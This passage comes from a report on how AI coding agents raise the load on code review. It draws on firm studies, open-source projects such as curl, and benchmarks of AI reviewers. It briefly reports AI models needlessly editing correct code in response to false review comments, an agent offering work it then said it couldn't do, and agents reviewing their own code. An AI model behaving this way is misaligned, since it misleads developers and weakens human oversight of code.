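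He and colleagues also looked for repairs by checking whether a developer who submitted an AI-authored change opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week or two. Developers did so slightly more often than after other changes, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since they could not see whether a fix touched the same files, and the check would miss a fix by a colleague.

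The study estimates that bug-fix changes per developer had grown 2.6-fold by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for changes of all kinds. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new code. The researchers cannot tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is about as much as these measures can support.

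### Slower review at several hundred firms

The other study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), covers far more companies in less detail. It uses records from Jellyfish, whose software lets companies track their engineering teams' work. The records combine GitHub activity, calendars, and data from Jira, a program in which teams list tasks and mark them as resolved. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for proprietary information but not for its scientific content.

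The two Harvard economists also used difference-in-differences, comparing firms that adopted coding agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This works if the adoption date has little to do with how a firm was already developing. They argue that the date depends mostly on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and pilot projects. Firms that hurry through those steps could also differ in other ways, which could bias the comparison.

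The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its numbers have changed between versions. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March, and Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) gives that version's review figures. The November 14 revision covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August, and Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarizes its results. Because the samples differ, the gap between the two columns does not measure growth over those months.

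| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Waiting and review time | +49%, submission to merge | +56.1%, submission to approval |
| Comments per change | +35% | +38.6% |

In the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and active review took 58.5% longer. The total time from submission to approval rose by a smaller percentage than either, which would be impossible if it were the sum of the two, so the three estimates presumably come from somewhat different calculations. Firms also moved people towards review. According to Woodruff, the economists estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%.

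The number of changes rose 35.7% and estimated review labor rose 43.4%, so labor per change rose only about 6%. If reviewing work per change had risen 58.5%, as time in "active" review did, total review labor would have risen 115%. Most of the extra "active" time was therefore probably spent waiting for the author to reply or for the reviewer to come back. This is a rough calculation from published averages, and it depends on how the economists define review labor.

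Bug reports per developer did not rise significantly, and the estimate was slightly negative. Since pull requests rose by more than a third, this implies about a quarter fewer bug reports per change, which is the best sign in either study that review was holding up. Still, people mostly report bugs in software that has reached them, and finished work grew by only 13.7%. As Woodruff points out, counting Jira bug reports is also very different from counting outages, and the paper has no data on incidents.

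Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams approve the added code unread, but he withdrew the claim after reading the revision. He now thinks the gap between 35.7% more changes and 13.7% more finished work comes from reviewers catching bad code and sending it back. That probably explains some of the gap, since the share of changes that reviewers returned for corrections nearly doubled in the August version. But the gap also includes changes that were still waiting and tasks that developers had split across several changes, so its size doesn't measure how much bad code reviewers stopped. Slow reviewers likewise explain only part of the wider gap between code and releases.

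### Why the two studies differ

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Chen and Stratton estimated the average number of comments per change, while He and colleagues counted the share of changes that received any human comment. These measures can move in opposite directions. If reviewers go from writing 3 comments on each of 39 changes in every 100 to writing 8 on each of 21, the average rises 44%, from 1.17 comments per change to 1.68, while the share of changes that receive any comment falls by nearly half.

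Something similar seems to have happened at the company with the doubling target. After June 2025, the average number of human comments on a developer's changes rose by roughly 40% (with one added to each average), even as the share of changes with a comment fell. By the economists' measure, review intensified there too.

AI comments could explain some of the rise at the other firms. In the August data, AI agents had written about 23% of all review comments by March 2026. If the 35% increase in comments per change includes AI comments, and there were almost none before, human comments per change rose by only about 4%. He et al. excluded AI comments from their counts.

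The two studies' findings on speed are also more similar than they seem. At the company with the target, review also slowed throughout 2025 before it began to let more changes through.

Company policy accounts for a difference between the two studies. The company in the first study gave engineers a public target for merged changes, which rewards quick approval, and had an AI reviewer on 84% of changes by the end. Most firms in the second study had bought AI reviewers but used them sparingly. In the August version, 80% of firms had such a tool, yet AI took part in only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Infobae. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes the 10.8% as the share of pull requests that AI was responsible for, which would be a different measure. But the comment counts also suggest that these firms used AI review less, since AI wrote about 23%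 of their comments, compared with about half at the company with the target.

The amount of extra work differed just as much. A firm can cope with a third more code changes by moving some people from writing to reviewing, but if changes tripled, it would have to triple its reviewing hours. The company in the first study had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

An average across firms can also hide firms that have stopped reading the code. For example, if review takes 20 hours at each of ten firms, and then nine slow to 33 hours while the tenth starts approving everything within 2, the average still rises by 50%, to about 30 hours. The sample may contain few such firms because, as Woodruff notes, companies that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most.

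The average firm in the second study may just be at an earlier stage than the company with the target, where waiting times grew first and coverage collapsed later, but this is hard to judge. When Jellyfish, the economists' data partner, announced a preliminary version of the research covering 500 companies, it said changes were moving through review and release faster and code quality was holding up. In the August version, however, review was slowing down. If other firms now follow the company with the target, a later revision would show review speeding up again, which would look like good news without figures for coverage. There is no sign of this so far, since waits are also long in the November version.

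Differences in measures and policy seem enough to explain most of the disagreement. A company can review some changes slowly and thoroughly while letting others through with little or no review, and researchers found this pattern at the one company where they looked at both.

### Who can do the extra reviewing

Changes at the firms in the second study waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, even though reviewing labor grew faster than the number of changes. The added labor should have shortened the queue. If the invented team received 35.7% more changes, it would need 68 hours of review a week instead of 50. With 43.4% more reviewing time, it would have 86 hours available, and its utilization would fall from 83% to 79%.

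Part of the answer may be that few people know any given piece of code, as with the invented team's billing program. In the November version, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff concludes that a company can't remove the bottleneck just by hiring, because new reviewers have to learn the system first. Firms don't appear to have tried, since in the August version Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI.

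A rule that only senior engineers may approve AI-written code would make the shortage worse. Staff and principal engineers, the two highest technical ranks, made up 71 of the 386 developers whose rank He and colleagues used in their analysis. If all 386 submitted changes at the average rate of April 2026, and 90% of those changes were AI-authored, each of the 71 would have to approve about 220 AI-written changes a month, or about 10 every working day. Before coding agents, the median reviewer at Google handled 4 changes a week. If the rule covered every AI-written change, approval would almost certainly become a formality. The rule makes more sense for a small class of risky changes, provided someone can identify them in advance.

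He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may merge without human review, to set targets for review coverage and depth alongside any output target, and to track code that people no longer read. They did not test this advice. Tracking unread code, at least, should take little work, because the company they studied already had the necessary records.

### Surveys and vendors' figures

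Companies that sell development tools publish larger and more dramatic numbers. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports data from LinearB, which measures software teams' productivity. The data cover 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers at 253 organizations. Changes by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. At the best-performing organizations, 79% of agents' changes were merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. At weaker organizations, only 37% of agents' changes were merged in that time.

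A fivefold wait is hard to reconcile with the 15% that He and colleagues found. They compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, while LinearB's headline figure doesn't seem to adjust for these factors. It probably also counts a different kind of change. In the company study, a developer was usually responsible for an AI-authored change and had a reason to chase a reviewer. LinearB's figures cover changes produced by agents, and one explanation ETN gives for the delay is that these may have no clear owner to get them finished. Some may also be experiments that nobody urgently wants. The delay could reflect unclear ownership more than limited review capacity, and LinearB sells a product that gives agents information about who owns which code.

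Opinion surveys are even weaker evidence. GitLab, which sells a platform for building and releasing software, surveyed 1,528 people who work in software development, security and operations. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that 85% of them agreed that AI had shifted the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. This shows how widespread the belief is, but not how long changes waited or whether reviewers missed more defects. Respondents may also have based their answers on headlines rather than on what was happening on their own teams.

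Companies also face this problem outside software. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews about AI at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Inc. Russia, the most common complaint, with 49 mentions, was the volume of AI output that people had to check. But checking had cancelled out the time saved in only 5% of the roughly 300 uses of AI that the interviews covered. The economists warn that their sample, drawn entirely from Anthropic's customers, doesn't represent the wider economy.

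One of those companies had hoped AI would spare it 90% of its planned hiring of staff to process applications. Its existing staff kept spending more than ten minutes checking each application, when two minutes were supposedly enough. Inc. Russia attributes this to workers' fear of losing their jobs. That may be right, but a company needs to know what the longer check catches before it can decide how long a check should take, and software companies mostly lack that information about their own reviews.

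### Projections to 2031

Chen and Stratton also built a model in which AI speeds up coding but changes the quality of what reaches reviewers. In the November version, they use it to simulate the next five years. Woodruff reports that if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 (about 10% a year) and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4% (about 35% a year).

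As in the production model of Demirer and colleagues, the ceiling in the first scenario arises because plentiful code cannot make up for scarce human effort. Its height depends on the economists' modeling assumptions, and they are projecting five years ahead from a much shorter experience with coding agents. According to Infobae, they expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if AI-written code becomes good enough to need less checking, though the August data showed no such improvement yet.

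Teams can speed up review in several ways, which the projection does not distinguish. Woodruff fears that executives who see the larger number will push teams towards the easiest ones, such as raising the limit for automatic approval, letting one model approve another's work or setting a target for the time to merge. Smaller changes and better tests would also shorten approval time, and a manager watching only that figure could not tell what had caused the drop.

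## How open-source projects absorb the review load

A company can choose who submits changes to its code and pay more people to review them, but an open-source project usually lets anyone propose a change, and many of its reviewers are volunteers. These reviewers, called maintainers, decide what gets merged. They can't require an outside contributor to answer comments or to come back in six months and fix a bug. A contributor who relied on a coding agent may not understand the change well enough to do either, and the maintainers then have to look after it themselves.

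Writing a plausible change used to take some knowledge of the project, which limited how many changes projects received. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* that AI has weakened that constraint.

### An early picture of agents' changes

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduces AIDev, a collection of 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by June 22, 2025. OpenAI's Codex, then about five weeks old, accounted for 90% of them. The researchers compared 7,122 agent-written changes with 6,628 human-written ones in projects with more than 500 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

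The table gives their results. The fourth and fifth columns are calculated from their percentages, assuming that every change not merged or rejected was still open.

| Author | Merged | Rejected | Still open | Merged, of those decided | Median hours to merge | Median hours to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7% | 83% | 3.9 | 27.6 |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13% | 75% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
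| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 15% | 62% | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27% | 71% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 3% | 50% | 2.2 | 93.9 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 30% | 54% | 17.2 | 4.6 |

Projects merged changes from each agent less often than changes from people. Copilot's rate is low partly because some of its changes were still awaiting a decision, and the Cursor and Claude Code rows cover fewer than 150 changes each. The agents have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how often projects merge agents' changes now.

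Half of the merged Codex changes were accepted within 18 minutes. Some were probably easy to review, since 21% of Codex's changes were to documentation, compared with 8% of changes written by people. Reviewers may also have been careless. In some cases, the person who merged the change may have been the one who asked Codex for it, so the 18 minutes may not measure review by a second person. One developer in the collection submitted 164 agent-written changes in three days, nearly as many as the 176 they had submitted without an agent over three years.

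### Changes with no recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) used a later version of AIDev to examine who reviewed agent-written pull requests. Of 33,596 such pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, 61.38% had no recorded review. Only AI reviewers handled another 23%, and a person took part in the remaining 16%. Agents wrote 71.58% of all review comments, and over a quarter of the comments people wrote were instructions to an agent.

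Maintainers seem to review AI agents' changes about as often as people's. When Duma and colleagues compared the two within the same projects, a person had visibly taken part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the people's. About 29% of the agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the people's. The comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the change.

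The high overall figure therefore comes from the other projects, where the sample contained agents' changes but none by people. By subtraction, about 74% of agents' changes in those projects had no recorded review, and a person visibly took part in about 10%. Many of these may be projects where one developer runs an agent and merges the result. The record would look the same whether that developer read every line before opening the pull request or none of it. Either way, no second person has read the code. Neither study counts how often authors merge their own agents' work.

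The record also omits some reviews by other people. Duma and colleagues classed every change without comments as unreviewed, though reviewers had probably approved some of them silently. Under that rule, 79% of changes at the company with the doubling target would have counted as lacking human review in April 2026, not 32%. On the other hand, Duma and colleagues counted a comment that said only "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review.

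The totals also depend on how researchers choose projects and define a review. Li and colleagues found that 75.3% of people's changes had no explicit review, more than twice the share Duma and colleagues found, though both teams started from the AIDev dataset. The comparison within the same projects is more trustworthy than either total.

### What reviewers say they do

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked 239 practitioners how they decide whether an AI-written change deserves their time. About half had reviewed more than 40 such changes. The respondents appear to be the same 239 whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

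Only 19% of respondents said they applied the same entry criteria whoever wrote the code, while 67% wanted the automated tests to pass first and 57% wanted a clear description. The most common reason to postpone or skip an AI-written change was a vague, generic description, which 65% selected. If a change passed its tests and claimed to tidy code without altering its behavior, 52% would probably accept a human-written version without further explanation, but only 20% would probably accept an AI-written one. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI-written code always came second and put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation.

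Respondents were fairly generous to newcomers they suspected of submitting AI output and then disappearing. 56% would have the newcomer show that they understood the code, and 38% would want a discussion before the pull request. Only 13% would close what looked like unedited AI output. When judging a newcomer's credibility, 82% rated a professional response to feedback as highly influential, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile.

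These are stated judgments, and projects' actual practice looks harsher in one respect and laxer in another. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that aggressive closing of pull requests was the most common countermeasure in an analysis of 281 project policies on AI. Yet in the AIDev records, Codex changes were merged in minutes, and people took part in reviews of agents' changes about as often as in reviews of people's changes. Respondents may have described how they would like to review. They may also differ from the developers in AIDev, many of whom could have been merging their own agents' work.

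### How large the flood is

The usual justification for limiting submissions is that projects receive more than they can handle. Afroz and colleagues tested this on 294 GitHub projects with at least 5,000 stars each. They fitted a model to weekly activity in 2023 and 2024, projected it through 2025, and compared the projection with actual activity. They had no comparison group, so the difference includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025.

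The 294 projects received 6.8% more pull requests than expected, or about 520 extra a week in total. The share they merged was only about 1% lower than expected. For one-time contributors, who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project, that share was 18% lower, a fall from about 50% to about 40%.

The paper calls this a structural crisis, but its averages are modest. Of the 520 extra pull requests a week, only about 25 came from one-time contributors, or roughly one per project every three months. Almost all the rest came from repeat contributors. Averages can hide a project in trouble, though. Kibana, a data-visualization program, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. The data also end in December 2025, before the strongest coding agents had spread widely.

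### Ways to limit what comes in

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Hora and Robbes found written policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. Afroz and colleagues describe two such policies as of July 2026. Ghostty, a terminal program, required disclosure, expected contributors to understand what they submitted, and penalized low-effort AI work. The Linux kernel required a human sign-off and a tag naming the AI assistance.

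Disclosing AI use takes honest contributors little effort and helps reviewers decide where to look. But it does little to reduce the number of changes, and contributors can still hide their AI use.

Some projects limit incoming contributions instead. In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), Ronacher argues that overloaded projects must do this. When he wrote in February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. He notes that many changes on such projects become too outdated to merge while they wait. His example of a project that limits contributions is Pi, an open-source coding agent that at the time automatically closed pull requests from anyone its maintainers did not already trust. The project also took "vacations" from outside contributions.

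### The curl project

The curl project has tried several ways to limit its review load in a single year, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about most of them. curl transfers data over networks and has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its problems began with vulnerability reports rather than pull requests, but the same few maintainers handle both.

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders a total of over $100,000 for reporting 87 real vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were. Some described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would stop the payments to remove the incentive to send in made-up reports. Money was probably not the whole explanation, since other projects that paid bounties,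 such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no similar rise in bad reports.

| Date in 2026 | What curl changed |
|---|---|
| January 31 | Ended the bounty and moved reports from the HackerOne platform to GitHub |
| March 1 | Returned to HackerOne, still without payments |
| July | Accepted no vulnerability reports for the month |
| October 24 (announced) | Limited each contributor to two open pull requests |
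| October 26 | Asked for low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities to be reported in public |

Reports to curl dried up in February, then returned in greater numbers and at much higher quality, most of them made with AI. By later in the spring, when *The pressure* was posted, they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. When someone asked what curl had done to improve them, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty therefore probably did little to improve the reports, and nobody can tell how many more would have come if curl had kept paying.

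The better reports did not reduce the workload. According to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), assessing a report takes hours to days, and good ones take longer than bad ones because he can't dismiss them quickly. In his weekly email of October 24, he described a stretch with about 10 new reports a day, which would take 20 hours a day to assess at two hours each.

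This work also took time away from code review. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg writes that the July pause let the maintainers get to pull requests they had been neglecting. He called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. It was too early to know whether attackers had benefited from it.

Yet AI-assisted reports have also made curl safer. Stenberg was never wholly hostile to them, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a news report that he knew of more than a hundred good ones when the bounty ended. In August 2026 he asked AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, to examine the whole codebase. AISLE (2026) says its system found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in the October release. The source is a vendor's press release, but it quotes Stenberg praising "detailed and accurate findings, backed up by a team of skilled humans". In *ignore the slop*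 (2026), he calls AI-made reports typically accurate, if too wordy, and says that ignoring them would leave users exposed.

A report can describe a real bug but wrongly label it a vulnerability. In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a free Anthropic scanning service it had signed up for. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Although 91% of the findings were real faults, a person had to identify the 11% that were vulnerabilities and needed urgent attention.

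Pull requests became a problem later. In January, Stenberg had not seen the low-quality AI submissions that other projects complained of. By October, he reported that AI-aided changes had risen steeply over about a month and varied in quality. Some contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations, and he suspected they didn't understand their own changes. The limit of two applies whether or not a contributor uses AI.

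Handling minor vulnerabilities in public is a different kind of remedy because it aims to bring in more people to do the work. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help assess reports and write advisories. Attackers can read the public reports too, which is presumably why curl still keeps the serious ones private.

### What limits cost newcomers

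Refusing pull requests from one-time contributors would reduce the review load only slightly, at least at large projects. The percentages that Afroz and colleagues report imply that these contributors opened about 450 of the roughly 8,200 pull requests a week in 2025. Refusing all of them would have cut the number of changes by 5 or 6%, and the projects would have lost around 180 changes a week that they chose to merge. The share of review time saved may be larger, since these contributors' changes often need more explanation. The saving would also be larger at a project like OpenClaw if outsiders submit most of its pull requests.

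The greater harm may be the loss of future maintainers, since today's regular contributors were once strangers with a first pull request. Afroz and colleagues quote mentors from several projects, some of which had stopped assigning beginners' tasks and one of which had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. Mentors also said that teaching had become harder because AI hides the mistakes that used to show what a beginner had misunderstood. No study seems to have measured how many future maintainers such limits turn away, and the loss would take years to appear.

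Some limits burden good newcomers much more than others. curl's cap doesn't affect a newcomer's first pull request, because one is within the limit. Explaining the change might take her half an hour, but is much harder for someone who hasn't read the code. A rule like Pi's may exclude her however good her work is, unless she can earn trust some other way.

Of the 229 practitioners Afroz and colleagues surveyed, 67% said they were likely to require contributors to show that they understand their changes, and 39% to require verified identity or a trusted member's endorsement. The most popular measures were stricter automated checks (73%) and closing submissions that show obvious warning signs without reading them (71%). Both take little effort from maintainers, but checking a newcomer's understanding uses the reviewing time that such requirements are meant to protect.

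## Tests and AI reviewers in place of human reading

AI reviewers and automated tests could take over much of the code reading that people do now. An AI reviewer comments on a change much as a colleague would. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and check its results against the correct ones. Whether either can replace human readers depends on how many defects it misses and how much time people must spend on its output.

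### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer sends the diff to a language model once and posts the reply. More elaborate ones let the model explore the code before commenting. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), the model can read and search the whole codebase both before and after the change, up to 500 lines at a time. It could check, for instance, whether other code still calls a function that the change removes. Its instructions limit it to problems that the change introduces or exposes. Each comment gives a file, a line, a description, a severity and the likely impact.

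Some companies give AI reviewers their own rules. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a reviewer built by the company GA technologies. Kleene can start with a list of when each of a project's rules applies, then open only the rules that seem relevant. It runs on the code author's machine before any colleague sees the change. It merges duplicate comments and withholds some comments entirely.

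Filtering can also discard real defects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested models with GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, whose standard instructions are to report only important findings. Telling the models to search more thoroughly and rank their findings by severity improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. The models still mostly read code rather than running it, and the best one, Claude Opus 5, ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

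AI reviewers usually comment without approving. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 reviewed pull requests and found no approvals among those that only AI reviewers had handled. But the company with the doubling target had begun to approve some changes automatically after AI review. Monperrus wants this to become normal, with an independent agent reviewing agent-written code and people stepping in only when it flags uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold. When an AI reviewer can approve changes, any problem it misses goes straight into the main codebase, whereas the main drawback of one that only comments is the time people spend on bad comments.

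### False alarms and missed defects

A false alarm is a comment about a problem that doesn't exist, and a missed defect is a real problem that the reviewer doesn't comment on. Precision is the share of comments that point to a real problem. A reviewer that comments more often usually misses fewer defects but has lower precision.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own tool with others on the same code changes. Claude Code, using Opus 4.6 or a model from Alibaba, found 23% to 29% of the listed issues with 7% to 8% precision. With Opus 4.8, it found only 13% of the issues but had 16% precision. OpenAI's Codex found 5% with 28% precision. These precision figures are probably too low, because a correct comment counts as a false alarm if the issue it raises is missing from the list. The comparison also comes from the makers of the tool that scored best.

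The hypothetical team receives 300 changes a week, which contain 60 defects in total. Suppose an AI reviewer finds half the defects, and a person needs 5 minutes to check each of its comments.

| Precision | Comments to check | Hours spent checking | Minutes left to read each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 5 | 11 |
| 25% | 120 | 10 | 10 |
| 7.5% | 400 | 33 | 5 |

The team had 12 minutes per change without the AI reviewer. At 7.5% precision, 370 of the AI reviewer's 400 comments are false alarms, and checking comments takes more than half of the team's 60 hours.

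Passing the comments to a coding agent saves this time but creates more code to check. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a test in which two of Anthropic's models received Copilot's comments on five pull requests that had nothing wrong with them. Both models edited the code needlessly in 12 of 15 runs.

An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench-v2* that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but that the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

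### How many defects AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the merge, and people found the other half afterwards. For each bug, the AI reviewers received the change that introduced it, with no indication that the change contained a bug. Three models then voted on whether any of a reviewer's comments had identified the bug.

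The table shows the share of bugs found. The last three columns average the two halves of the benchmark.

| Model | Caught by people in review (top 5 comments) | Found after merge (top 5) | All bugs (top 5) | All bugs (first comment only) | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 48% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 58% | 39% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 72% | 42% | 6.3 |
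| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 57% | 37% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 33% | 44% | 30% | 3.1 |

Opus 5 found a larger share of the bugs than Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, by 24 percentage points. The gain was only 6 points when counting just each model's first comment, so most of the improvement came from later comments, and Opus 5 wrote nearly three times as many comments. The benchmark doesn't score comments that don't identify one of the bugs, so it can't show how many of them were false alarms.

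Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and Opus 5 together catch 82.1%. The researchers chose the bugs so that people had caught half of them, so the 50% does not measure human skill. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 caught. This sum assumes that people would still catch the same bugs when they can see AI comments, but those comments can steer where reviewers look.

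Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. In November 2026, Pereira and colleagues at the software company Nutanix published the latest benchmark from a team with no model of its own in the test. It uses 174 defects from 11 Python projects and an older generation of models. The best two, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about 33% of the defects after several rounds of criticizing their own reviews.

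The two benchmark results, 72% and 33%, conflict less than they appear to. All the defects in the Nutanix set had escaped the original review, and Yang and colleagues also measured 33% for GPT-5 mini on escaped bugs. The exact match is partly luck, because the projects and setups differ, but newer models and easier bugs probably account for much of the gap between 72% and 33%.

Results on public projects may overstate how well AI reviewers perform, because their training data could have included the code and its later fixes. On 800 bugs from two large private codebases, performance was up to 25.5% lower than on public bugs. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the public ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop.

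These numbers are still better than the invented team's. Its hurried reviewers catch 30% of defects, so 42 of the 60 escape each week. An AI reviewer that caught 72% would let 17 escape, and one that caught 45% would let 33 escape. At $2.97 a review, Opus 5's cost in the benchmark, 300 reviews would cost about $900 a week. The 30% is invented, but if real reviewers catch a similar share, an AI reviewer might well find more ordinary bugs than they do.

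### AI reviewers on real projects

Developers on open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of what people suggested. These figures come from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects through November 2025.

AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, but almost the same number were adopted from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. That left about 73,000 unused suggestions from AI reviewers and 11,000 from people. It is unclear how much time the unused ones took up, because about 86% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment.

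An AI suggestion that a developer doesn't adopt may still have been useful. The researchers examined 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but were not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In another 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem a different way, so the comment was probably useful.

People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when they reviewed AI-written code, about 1.97 per conversation instead of 1.76, which adds little work to each conversation. Some of the increase came from agents' replies. In one conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and later explained that it couldn't.

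AI reviewers also leave out part of what human reviewers do. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or pointed to defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments tried to understand it, for example by asking why the author had removed something. A team that relied only on AI reviewers would lose those questions, which are one of the ways its members learn the codebase.

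In a paper for the 2026 Mining Software Repositories conference, Chowdhury and colleagues found that projects merged 45.2% of agent-written pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. AI review didn't necessarily cause the lower rate, because a maintainer who doesn't want a change may never comment on it, which leaves it in the AI-only group.

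The researchers suspected that noisy comments contributed. Of the 98 pull requests with only AI reviewers that projects closed without merging, 60.2% had comments that were mostly noise. The researchers identified useful comments partly by searching for keywords about problems such as crashes and vulnerabilities, so a plainly worded report of a wrong result could count as noise. They did not measure noise in the pull requests that projects merged. They also counted GitHub's security scanner as a reviewer, and it handled 36 of the 98.

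*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 1.02 million pull requests, found that reviews started by AI agents led to faster decisions in many projects, but that most ways of involving AI carried more quality risk than human review alone. Both results depend heavily on the study's measures. It divided review time by the size of the change, which makes reviews of long changes look quick, and AI agents tended to review longer changes. One of its warning signs was a single reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes, so an AI reviewer that comments on every change triggers the warning however good its comments are.

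### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

A second check helps most when it misses different defects from the first. If an author and a reviewer each miss 30% of defects, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, and 30% when they miss the same ones.

Suppose an agent is asked to make a billing program charge customers once a month, and it writes code that charges them every 30 days. An AI reviewer and the agent that writes the tests read the same request and also assume that a month means 30 days. The tests pass and the reviewer has no objections, but the program charges a customer on January 1 and again on January 31. The three agents' agreement adds almost no evidence that the code is correct, because none of them checked the assumption with anyone who knew what the request meant.

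Where AI both writes and reviews code, the same agent may often do both. Of the 278,790 conversations, only 928 began with an AI reviewer commenting on AI-written code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work.

Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that AI review without a separate statement of the requirement is circular, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. He tested this in three small experiments. Each used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each AI reviewer examined every function five times.

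In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them in every run. In the second, the bugs broke industry-specific rules. Claude caught three of these in all five runs, a fourth in four runs, and the fifth in none. The fifth bug used the wrong method for estimating interest rates between two known points. The code was tidy and would have been correct in another setting, so nothing in it revealed the rule it broke.

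In an earlier attempt at the second experiment, the functions came with short descriptions that stated the rules, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. Zietsman removed the rules from the descriptions and started again.

The third experiment used four AI reviewers and more obscure rules. The table shows how many of the five runs caught each bug.

| What the function handled | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
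|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

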